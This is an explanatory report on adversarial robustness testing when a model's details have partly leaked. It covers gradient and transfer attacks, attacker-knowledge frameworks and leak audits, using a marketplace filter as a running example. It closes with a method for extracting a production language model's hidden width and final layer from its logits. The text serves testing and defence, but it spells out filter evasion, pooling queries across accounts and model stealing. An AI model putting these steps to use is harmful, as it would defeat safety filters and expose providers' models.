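# Adversarial robustness testing for machine-learning models whose details have partly leaked

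## Adversarial examples and why an attacker's knowledge matters

Adversarial robustness testing measures how often a machine-learning model fails when an attacker alters its inputs. The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model, and few deployed models are fully secret or fully public.

An online marketplace might use an image model to screen sellers' photographs for prohibited goods. Training such a model from scratch takes more data and computing power than most firms have, so the marketplace's engineers download a public one. This base model has already been trained on a huge collection of images and responds to the edges and patterns that matter in most visual tasks. The engineers train it further on their own private photographs of permitted and prohibited goods to produce a fine-tuned model. They run this model on graphics processors (GPUs) that they rent from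 a cloud provider and share with its other customers. Fine-tuning a public model and renting cloud hardware are both common practices. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues, 2020) describes both, and notes that a downloaded image network can reach state-of-the-art results on a new task after a little further training on a single GPU.

A seller who wants to get a banned item past the filter cannot download the fine-tuned model. Public documents, the service's own answers or traces on the shared hardware may still give away a good deal:

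- which base model the engineers started from, and so the exact weights it had before fine-tuning (weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine every output);
- the architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the network's layers;
- some of the fine-tuned weights themselves;
- how the engineers did the fine-tuning, for instance whether they retrained every layer or only the last few;
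- some of the private photographs, or others much like them;
- the logits, which are the raw scores behind each verdict.

This report uses "leakage" as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, does, to mean the exposure of restricted information about a model's training data, weights or architecture. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for a different problem, in which test data slip into a training set and inflate a model's scores.

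### What a test counts

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found that alterations people could hardly see could change an image network's prediction. In a more recent example from Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, the image classifier VGG-19 recognised a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassified the same picture after a change of at most 4/255 to each pixel value. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for text, audio and malware detectors.

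Any test has to limit how much the attacker can alter the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε (epsilon). Most image tests cap the largest change to any single number in the input, known as the ℓ∞ distance. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to eight levels. Other tests cap the overall size of the change (ℓ2, the square root of the summed squares), which permits a large change in a few places. If the budget is too large, the test is meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier can withstand.

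Attacks also differ in aim. If the marketplace's model sorted goods into a hundred categories, a seller who wanted a knife classified as anything else would be making an untargeted attack. A seller who wanted it classified as a sponge would be making a targeted attack, which is harder.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's aim on the target model. Researchers differ on which attempts to count. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) count every test image. Under the second rule, if a model misclassifies a quarter of ordinary images, an attacker who changes nothing has a success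 rate of 25%.

### Why gradients require the weights

Most strong attacks follow the gradient. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells the attacker which way to nudge each input number to make the answer worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues made standard and that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats as the usual benchmark, repeats one small move:

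$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x^{t}$ is the input after $t$ steps, $y is the correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla$ is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

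Suppose the marketplace's filter takes two numbers instead of a photograph. It computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.8$ and calls an item prohibited when the score is above zero. A banned item with the input (0.60, 0.40) scores 1.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.20, so the filter catches it. The budget is 0.10 per number and the step size is 0.05. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that for a model this simple, the signs of the gradient are the signs of the weights reversed. The weights are 3 and −2, so the attacker lowers the first number and raises the second, which gives (0.55, 0.45). The new score is 1.65 − 0.90 − 0.80 = −0.05, and the item gets through. Both changes are within the budget, so the projection does nothing. A second step would reach the edge of the budget at (0.50, 0.50), and the projection would undo a third.

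The attacker read those two signs off the weights. The three other ways to move both numbers by 0.05 leave the score at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45, all still prohibited. With two numbers, a person could try every combination, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, which makes guessing hopeless. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why knowing the right signs helps so much with an input that large. When every tiny change pushes the score the same way, the effects add up in proportion to how many numbers the input contains, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right under random noise that left the digits hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

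In a deep network, the gradient is calculated backwards from the loss through every layer, using each layer's weights. An attacker who wants the exact gradient therefore needs both the architecture and the full set of weights. The gradient also changes with the input, so projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it at every step.

### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who lacks the weights can query the target and estimate the gradient from its answers. In the two-number example, raising the first number from 0.60 to 0.61 lifts the score from 0.20 to 0.23, which reveals that its weight is 3. According to Arakelyan and colleagues, each adversarial example usually takes between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, and a service can charge for queries or cap them. It can also return only a label instead of a score, which gives the attacker less information per query. These limits slow an attack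 but do not necessarily stop it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) designed attacks for services that restrict queries, show only some scores or show only labels, and carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image classifier.

The alternative is a transfer attack. The attacker obtains or trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target. They then run PGD on the surrogate with full access and submit the result to the target in the hope that it works there too. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by training the surrogate on the target's outputs.

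The toy filter shows when this succeeds. A surrogate with weights 2.5 and −1 has the wrong values but the right signs, so PGD produces the same step as before and the attack transfers. A surrogate with weights 2 and 1 has the wrong sign on the second weight and leads PGD to (0.55, 0.35), which the target still rejects. That direction is partly right, so it would work with a budget above 0.20 per number. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, that the attacker's direction only has to align partly with the target's gradient if the budget is large enough.

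Adversarial examples transfer between real models more often than one might expect. In the 2013 experiments on digits, examples that always fooled one small network also fooled a network half as wide 20.3% of the time. Some examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

One explanation for why adversarial examples transfer is geometric. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) explains that an adversarial example transfers only if the alteration also crosses one of the target's boundaries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between different models' boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). For two digit-recognising networks, the average distance from an image to the first network's boundary, along the attack direction,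 was 1.64, while the gap between the two networks' boundaries in that direction was only 0.32. An attacker who goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary has therefore usually crossed the target's as well.

A second explanation, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is that models learn patterns in image data that predict the label well but that people do not notice and a tiny change can flip. To show that these patterns are predictive, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing model classified it as some other class, then labelled it with that class. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new model trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so it must have learned from the patterns people do not notice. Two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the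 same fragile patterns, and an alteration that flips them will mislead both. The effect seems to be stronger between closely related architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that two sizes of DenseNet, a network family, had strongly overlapping features and that attacks transferred well between them.

Both explanations suggest that a leak helps because it lets the attacker build a surrogate that resembles the target more closely. Even so, transfer is not certain. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a digit-recognition task on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between two simple kinds of model, although the models were vulnerable to direct attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that different models' boundaries line up well around an image, but that the models assign different labels to images further away. This makes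 targeted attacks harder to transfer, because they need both models to assign the same label beyond the boundary, while untargeted attacks only need to cross it.

### Four terms for access

| Term | What the attacker has | The marketplace seller, for example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The full model | Holds a stolen copy of the fine-tuned model |
| Grey-box | Part of the model, its data or its training | Knows the base model, or has some of the private photographs |
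| Black-box | Only the ability to query | Uploads test photographs and reads the verdicts |
| No-box | No interaction with the model before the attack | Must get a single listing through at the first try |

Published papers use these terms more loosely than the table does. Mamede and colleagues call their transfer tests black-box, although their attacker never sees the target's predictions while preparing the attack. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) deny the attacker queries, model details and the training set, but allow a handful of similar images for training a surrogate. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) rules out even the surrogate and the data.

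No-box attackers can still do harm. Using ten face images to prepare each adversarial example, Li and colleagues cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. Their perturbation budgets were large, though, at 0.08 to 0.1 of the pixel range, or around three times 8/255.

### Why a single robustness figure means little

Mądry and colleagues tested one model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They had used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. On unaltered images the model was right 87.3% of the time. Against seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was:

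- 50.0% when the attacker used the model itself;
- 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy;
- 86.0% when the attacker used a copy that had trained only on ordinary images.

Each figure applies to only one kind of attacker, so a reader who saw only the last would think the model almost immune, and a reader who saw only the first would think it wrong half the time. Mądry and colleagues label the middle figure black-box, but an attacker needs to know the architecture, the training data and the training method to make such a copy, which would ordinarily count as grey-box knowledge.

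The spread can be far wider. Across 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, Mamede and colleagues recorded average white-box success rates of 99.78% and 99.96% for their two attack methods. When they averaged over attacks built on the other detectors, the rates dropped to 7.21% and 19.52%. Transfer rose when the surrogate shared the target's architecture, pre-training or training data. When they counted an image as successfully attacked if any attack from any other detector worked on it, the average rate was 96.37%. That figure is an upper bound, since an attacker with no feedback from the target would not know which attempt to submit. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a low success rate from one badly matched surrogate.

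Labelling a robustness figure "grey-box" helps only a little. A seller who knows the marketplace's base model and a seller who holds twenty of its private photographs are both grey-box attackers, but the filter may not resist them equally well. *SoK* (2024), a framework for describing what adversaries know, therefore replaces such labels with exact statements of the information an attacker can extract.

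## Stating what the attacker knows

Researchers use the term "grey-box" in at least five ways:

- The attacker has the model but not its dataset, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025).
- The attacker knows the task, the kind of data and roughly the family of model, but not the exact architecture, in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025).
- The attacker knows the architecture without the weights, or has similar training data, according to Guo and colleagues.
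- The attacker knows about a defence and can run inputs through it, but cannot compute gradients through it, in *Keep It Real* (2025).
- The attacker knows the base model, the fine-tuning method and the number of training examples, holds some similar data and can query the result, in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025).

A seller with a stolen copy of the filter but none of the private photographs would be a grey-box attacker in the radio paper but a white-box one for Guo and colleagues. The meaning of "black-box" also varies. In *Keep It Real*, even the black-box attacker may use the classifier's gradients, and lacks only the knowledge that a defence exists. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* that in much black-box research the attacker knows the architecture.

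A tester can avoid the confusion by writing down a knowledge level, an exact statement of what the attacker knows and may query.

### Knowledge as a list

An older way to do this is to go through the parts of a machine-learning system one at a time. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe the attacker's knowledge with four items:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of features the model reads, $f$ is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and $w$ is the trained parameters and settings. A hat over an item means that the attacker has only an approximation of it. Four cases follow:

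- Perfect knowledge, $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$. Testing this case gives an upper bound on the damage.
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data, $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. The attacker knows the features and the type of model, collects similar data and trains a surrogate.
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. The attacker has to guess the type of model as well.
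- Zero knowledge, $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$.

All four items in the zero-knowledge case carry a hat because, as Biggio and Roli argue, nobody attacks a system knowing nothing about it. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behavior. Adding code that never runs does not affect such a detector, so an attacker needs some idea of which features the detector uses. Likewise, any seller on the marketplace knows that the filter takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of goods.

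The hat covers very different levels of knowledge, though. A seller with twenty photographs like the private ones and a seller with half of the actual collection both get $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. The public weights of the marketplace's base model would count as $\hat{w}$, and so would the weights of a surrogate that a seller trained from scratch. The list also has no entry for queries or defences.

### Oracles in four categories

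*SoK*, the 2024 framework by Lucas Fenaux and Florian Kerschbaum, is more exact. It represents each piece of knowledge as an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary machine that the attacker can consult, and defines the knowledge by what the machine returns. One oracle returns the model's weights, while another returns the model's scores for a photograph the attacker submits. An oracle can also count the queries left, which makes a query cap part of the definition.

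Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the oracles into four categories, which they drew from the attacks they found in the literature.

| Category | What the attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Model | All the parameters; the exact architecture; a list of architectures that includes the right one; scores in reply to queries; labels in reply to queries |
| Data | The training data; other data from the same distribution; data from elsewhere |
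| Training | The complete training procedure; or some fact about it, such as the loss function |
| Defence | The defence and its settings; the defence without its exact settings; a list of possible defences |

They then set up the attack as a game. The attacker receives a starting image, a checker that tells permitted alterations from forbidden ones (for example, by measuring them against the perturbation budget) and, for a targeted attack, the label to aim for. An attempt succeeds only if the altered image passes the defender's own checker and the model then gives the answer the attacker wanted. The two checkers may differ. For example, a seller might not know how much distortion would make a human moderator suspicious, so testers should write down even the assumption that the attacker knows the budget.

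### Which knowledge outranks which

One oracle dominates another if it makes the other unnecessary. In *SoK* this happens in three ways:

- An efficient algorithm can compute the second oracle's answer from the first's.
- Both oracles return lists of candidates, and the first list is a narrower selection from the second. A single correct answer also dominates any list that contains it.
- The oracles return several items each, and every item from the second has an item from the first that dominates it.

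An attacker who has the model's parameters knows at least as much as one who has its scores and exact architecture, because the first attacker can work out the architecture from the weights and run the model on any input. For some simple models, an attacker can also work out the parameters from the scores and architecture. Three queries are enough to find both weights and the constant in the toy filter's score, $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.8$: (0, 0) returns −0.8, (1, 0) returns 2.2 and (0, 1) returns −2.8. For a nonlinear network, however, infinitely many sets of weights can fit any finite number of scores, so an attacker can approximate the weights but cannot always recover them.

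Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. To prove that labels do not dominate scores, Fenaux and Kerschbaum imagine two models that give the same scores on every input except one, where the scores differ but the label is the same. An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell the two models apart.

In the model category, the parameters therefore rank highest, followed directly by scores plus the exact architecture. Below that, the order branches, because an attacker could get labels instead of scores, or a list of possible architectures instead of the exact one. The rule doesn't rank either loss as worse than the other. It also doesn't rank scores alone against the architecture alone, because neither can be computed from the other.

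The levels of knowledge in the defence category form a chain. Suppose the marketplace compresses every photograph before classifying it, which can remove small alterations. Knowing the compression method and its setting dominates knowing only the method, which dominates having a list of methods the engineers might have used. In the training category, knowing the complete procedure dominates knowing any part of it, but neither of two separate facts, such as the loss function and the number of layers retrained, dominates the other.

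The rule does not rank any single kind of data above another. An attacker with both training data and outside data dominates an attacker with only one of them, but training data alone does not dominate outside data alone. Two hundred of the marketplace's private photographs would surely help a seller more than two hundred pictures of cats, but neither set dominates the other because no algorithm turns one into the other. Domination depends on what the attacker could work out, not on how much harm the attacker could do.

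The rule also works badly for amounts of data, because it treats a smaller set as a narrower list of candidates. Taken literally, it would rank an attacker who holds twenty of the private photographs above one who holds the whole collection. Testers should record how many examples the attacker holds and compare those numbers directly.

### A knowledge table for the marketplace

Fenaux and Kerschbaum fill in a table of this kind for the attacks that Mądry and colleagues ran on their adversarially trained model. The two attackers who trained their own copy of the model have identical entries for model, data and training, and differ only in whether they know that the defence is adversarial training. Knowing this lowers the model's accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 64.2%. The difference of 21.8 percentage points is the gain from leakage, defined as the attack success rate with a leaked item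 minus the rate without it, on the same inputs and with the same budget.

The example also shows that the categories overlap. Adversarial training is both a training method and a defence, so a tester can list it under either, as long as they do not mark the same fact as known in one column and unknown in another.

The table below does the same for the marketplace. Each row changes one thing, so a tester can attribute any difference in success to that leak. The numbers are only examples.

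| Knowledge level | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Labels for 50 uploads; ten likely architectures | 1,000 public photographs of goods | Nothing | Compression and its setting |
| Base model known | Labels for 50 uploads; exact architecture | As outsider | Fine-tuned from a known public model | As outsider |
| Recipe known | As "base model known" | As outsider | Known public model; only the last layers retrained | As outsider |
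| Scores exposed | Scores for 50 uploads; ten likely architectures | As outsider | Nothing | As outsider |
| Photographs leaked | As outsider | The public photographs and 200 private ones | Nothing | As outsider |
| Weights stolen | All the fine-tuned weights | As outsider | Nothing | As outsider |

The comparison for "recipe known" is with "base model known". Every other row compares with "outsider".

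The framework has no separate entry for a base model. It can be recorded under training, as the starting point, but its name also reveals the architecture, so one leak changes two columns. The framework also has no entry for a share of the weights, although a tester can define an oracle that returns, say, the first ten layers. An oracle that returns the full weights would dominate this one because it reveals everything this one does.

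Every row assumes that the attacker knows the defence. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, which it notes is standard in computer security. Research on adversarial examples has been less strict. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 attack papers and found none in which the attacker used any information about a defence.

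Even the thief who has all the weights does not have everything the seller with 200 private photographs has, because those exact photographs cannot be recovered from the weights. The weights are almost certainly more useful for fooling the filter, but only a test can show how much more.

### Published attacks sorted by knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum narrowed their collection to twenty papers and compared the published success rates to see how much each kind of knowledge helps. The figures below are for untargeted attacks on undefended models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. LGV, ATA, BIA, SSAH, Pixle and MASSA are attack methods.

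| What the attacker has, according to Fenaux and Kerschbaum | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Possible architectures, training data and training function | LGV 72.4%, ATA 79.65%, BIA 93.48% |
| Possible architectures, other data and training function | SSAH 19.14% |
| Parameters, in some cases with data | LGV 97.1%, BIA 97.82%, SSAH 98.56%, ATA 100% |
| Scores from queries, nothing else | Pixle 98.5% |
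| Labels from queries, nothing else | MASSA 99.49% |

(For SSAH with parameters, *SoK* prints 95.56% in one place and 98.56% in another. Only the higher figure fits the score that it calculates from it.)

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, provided the attacker has the training data and the training function. Most of the transfer papers they read assumed that knowledge without stating it. They set aside the 19.14% result because it comes from a single target model and is far below the rest. They also describe the attacker's data for that result in two ways, so it is hard to know which row the result belongs in.

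The numbers are weak evidence, partly because the attacks have different limits. BIA may shift each colour value by up to 10/256 and SSAH by up to 8/256, while ATA may replace 1,024 pixels entirely. MASSA limits the overall size of the change, and *SoK* gives no limit for LGV. The averages also cover different target models, and every figure comes from the attack's own inventors.

The attacker in the bottom row of the table sees only labels, yet does better than three of the four attackers listed as having the parameters. This comparison is a misleading measure of the knowledge's value, because anyone with the parameters can compute the labels and run the same attack. The difference must come from the methods, budgets or target models. A tester can check whether success falls when an attacker is given more knowledge without losing any. If it does, the better-informed attacker was using the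 wrong attack.

The LGV figure also doesn't belong in the parameters row, because the attacker never had the target's weights. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reports a 97.1% success rate for attacks prepared on ResNet-50 surrogates and tested against a separately trained ResNet-50.

Their own results make a better comparison, since they used the same images and the same kind of surrogate against every target. With two add-on techniques, the attack succeeded against:

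- ResNet-50, the surrogate's own architecture, 96.9% of the time;
- ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, 89.6% of the time;
- VGG-19, an older design, 82.2% of the time;
- Inception-v3, another different design, 45.4% of the time.

The results suggest that a matching architecture can produce much of the effect that *SoK* attributes to the parameters. It may not explain the whole drop, because some networks may be easier to fool than others.

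The compared papers tested almost no defended models. On ImageNet, only one paper attacked any, using access to the models' parameters, and its average success rate was 68.50%. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that a transfer attack called AEG did about as well against defended models as white-box attacks, although the models were different. AEG succeeded 41% to 52% of the time against four models that shared one type of defence, but only 21.6% of the time against the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images.

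### Adjusting for ordinary mistakes

Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a relative performance score to correct for the mistakes that a model makes on unaltered images:

$$\Upsilon = \xi_{\text{attack}}^2 - \xi_{\text{clean}}^2$$

Here $\xi_{\text{attack}}$ is the model's error rate on the attacker's inputs and $\xi_{\text{clean}}$ is its error rate on clean ones. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the attack causes fewer errors than leaving the images unaltered. BIA's transfer attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 95.56% of the time, and the model was wrong on 24.39% of clean images, so the score is 0.9556² − 0.2439² = 0.913 − 0.059 = 0.854.

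Because the score is a difference of squares, it equals the difference between the two rates multiplied by their sum. It therefore gives extra credit to attacks that come close to breaking a model completely. With the clean error rate held fixed, raising the success rate from 85% to 95% adds 0.18 to the score, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds 0.09.

The drawback is that the score no longer has a plain meaning and can reverse a ranking. In the tests on defended ImageNet models, the attack raised a WideResNet's error rate by 29.4 points, from 31.54% to 60.9%, and a ResNet-18's by 27.3 points, from 47.08% to 74.34%. The WideResNet lost more accuracy, but its score is 0.271, compared with 0.331 for the ResNet-18, which was less accurate to begin with.

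The correction can also go wrong if the clean error rate comes from different images. Gubri and colleagues used only images that all their target models classified correctly, so the clean error rate in their test was zero. But when *SoK* scores their attack on ResNet-152, it subtracts an error rate of 22.66%, taken from the BIA paper. This gives a score of 0.751 instead of the correct 0.803.

A test of leakage compares two attackers on the same model and the same images, so the clean error rate cancels out when the tester subtracts one success rate from the other. The test therefore does not need the score, which would distort the result by squaring the success rates. A leak that raises success from 10% to 30% would count for 0.08, and one that raises it from 70% to 90% would count for 0.32, though each adds 20 successful attacks per hundred images. It is clearer to report both success rates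 and the clean error rate.

### What attackers can reach in practice

Testing many levels of attacker knowledge takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones occur in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. The largest group, 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave no access to inputs, outputs, weights or training data. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack.

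About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet the attacks in eight of the eleven black-box papers compared needed that many. For a service like the marketplace, testing with a cap of 50 uploads and with no cap is therefore more useful than testing with a cap of 500.

The survey also suggests that knowledge of the base model deserves its own row, since 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models. An attacker could also collect part of some private training datasets without any leak. Among respondents who kept their training data closed to outsiders, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from there.

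These figures describe the access that firms knew they were giving in mid-2023. They do not cover leaks through traces on shared hardware or careless documentation, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. Most respondents came from Europe and North America, and many skipped some questions. The researchers also dropped a planned question about whether services hide their confidence scores, so the survey does not show how many attackers would see scores and how many would see only labels.

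### Attackers who combine attacks

A knowledge level describes where the attacker starts. One attack can supply what another needs, and then the attacker moves up the table.

Liu and colleagues measured this for attacks on privacy. On one image classifier, an attacker trying to infer a hidden attribute of an input was right 50.0% of the time. When the attacker first worked out how common the attribute was in the training data, accuracy rose to 89.4%. Adversarial examples raised the accuracy of guessing whether an image was in the training set from 66.4% to 85.1%. The study left out model stealing because it turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one, but that kind of move matters most for the marketplace.

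Duddu and colleagues list four things that make a transfer attack more likely to work: better data, data distributed more like the training set, a surrogate model that behaves more like the target, and a surrogate with a more similar architecture. They then match each to the attacks that can provide it. Model stealing can provide the behaviour and the architecture, while reconstructing training examples provides better data. An attacker who already knows the architecture from a leak has less to gain from stealing the model, and one who has the weights has nothing to gain from it.

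Duddu and colleagues tested five combinations. In one, the attacker tried to tell whether a particular group made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a training set. Accuracy averaged 70% with surrogates that the attacker had trained independently and 99% with surrogates copied from the target's answers. When the attacker replaced half of their own data with reconstructed training images, the rate of detecting training-set members rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, but when they replaced three-quarters, the rate was only 2.1%. The researchers suspect that errors in the reconstructions had built up.

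None of the five tests ended with an attempt to fool the model. Earlier researchers had shown that stealing a model makes it easier to fool. Other routes, such as reconstructing photographs first, might also help a transfer attack, but this is still a prediction.

The most immediate consequence for the marketplace is that sellers can get around the query cap by pooling answers. An attacker searching for one adversarial example usually discards the answers to failed attempts. As Duddu and colleagues point out, those answers are valuable to someone else training a copy of the model, so the two have a reason to trade or share the cost. Ten sellers with 50 uploads each can pool 500 labels. The "outsider" row should therefore give the number of accounts the attacker controls or can buy answers from, and the 50 uploads should include any used to steal the model first.

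## Finding out what a deployed model gives away

Engineers can easily misjudge what outsiders can learn about their service, so each entry in a knowledge table needs evidence. An audit should start with what anyone can read for free and finish with what requires a rented machine or a break-in, because the free sources often make the later ones unnecessary or easier to use. For each channel, the auditor records what it reveals, how certain the inference is, who could make it and the supporting evidence. The auditor can also check each guess against the company's build records, which an attacker cannot do.

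### Published facts

A model's name sometimes gives away how it was made. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested 56 language models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. One is named "flowertune-medical-lora-qwen2.5-7b-instruct". The name identifies the base model (Qwen2.5, in its 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version), the subject of the fine-tuning (medicine) and the method (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged).

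Other documents reveal the remaining details. A configuration file usually lists the type, number and size of the layers. A licence notice may have to credit the base model, and a training script can show which layers the engineers retrained. Deleting a careless upload doesn't always help, because the file may survive in the repository's history or in someone else's copy.

The service itself may publish such facts too. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* describes a 2025 image-classification service with a web address that returns the available model versions and the type of processor in use. Callers can choose a version, run five models together and set how many predictions they get back. These features are sensible for a research tool, but on the marketplace's filter they would let a seller see when the model changed and compare the old version with the new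 one.

But documents can be wrong or out of date. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool that compares samples of models' weights, treats the "base model" tag on a model's page as a claim to check. Its benchmark uses 15 models whose publishers documented their parentage in technical reports, release notes or other documentation. For each model, the tool has to rank the true parent above seven other candidates. The marketplace's auditor has the filter's weights, so it could make the same kind of comparison.

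Anyone can read a published page or file, so if one matches the build records, the details it gives about the model have leaked. The auditor should keep a dated copy of each page or file, along with its address and the build record that confirms or contradicts it.

### Why scores reveal a language model's width

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, $h$. The final layer then computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

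$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the hidden state, $W$ is the final layer's weights, with one row per token, and $z$ is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the width of the hidden state. For example, LLaMA's versions have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

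Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

| Token | Weights (hidden) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns. From the first two tokens, they can guess that column C is twice column A plus column B. The other three tokens fit the same formula exactly, which would be very unlikely if the columns were unrelated. Every further prompt would also give a column that is a mixture of A and B, because every hidden state is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the table is the number of columns needed to build all the others. Here it is 2, the same as the width.

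The logits do not completely determine the final layer's weights, because doubling every weight in that layer and halving every hidden state would produce the same logits. Carlini and colleagues could therefore recover the layer only up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

In a real model, rounding errors make every new column slightly different from any mixture of the old ones, so an auditor has to count only the directions in which the answers vary substantially. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and recovered the width to within about one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

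Many services return log-probabilities instead of logits. Log-probabilities are logits minus a constant that differs between columns, which can raise the rank by one, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains. Subtracting one token's value from all the others in its column removes the constant.

The method only works if the model has more outputs than its hidden width. The marketplace's filter has two outputs, permitted and prohibited, so a matrix of its answers can never have a rank above 2, whatever the network's width. But if the engineers froze the base model and trained a single new layer on top, a seller who knew the base model could compute the hidden state of any photograph and use the filter's scores to solve for the new layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier work that extracted a private final layer from behind a public model in a similar way. With a width of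 2,048, each raw score depends on 2,048 weights and a constant, so 2,049 sufficiently varied photographs would be enough if the service did not round its scores. At 50 uploads per account, that would take 41 accounts.

### What language-model services have exposed

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its production models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
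|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers kept the last two secret at the company's request and deleted the data from the attack.

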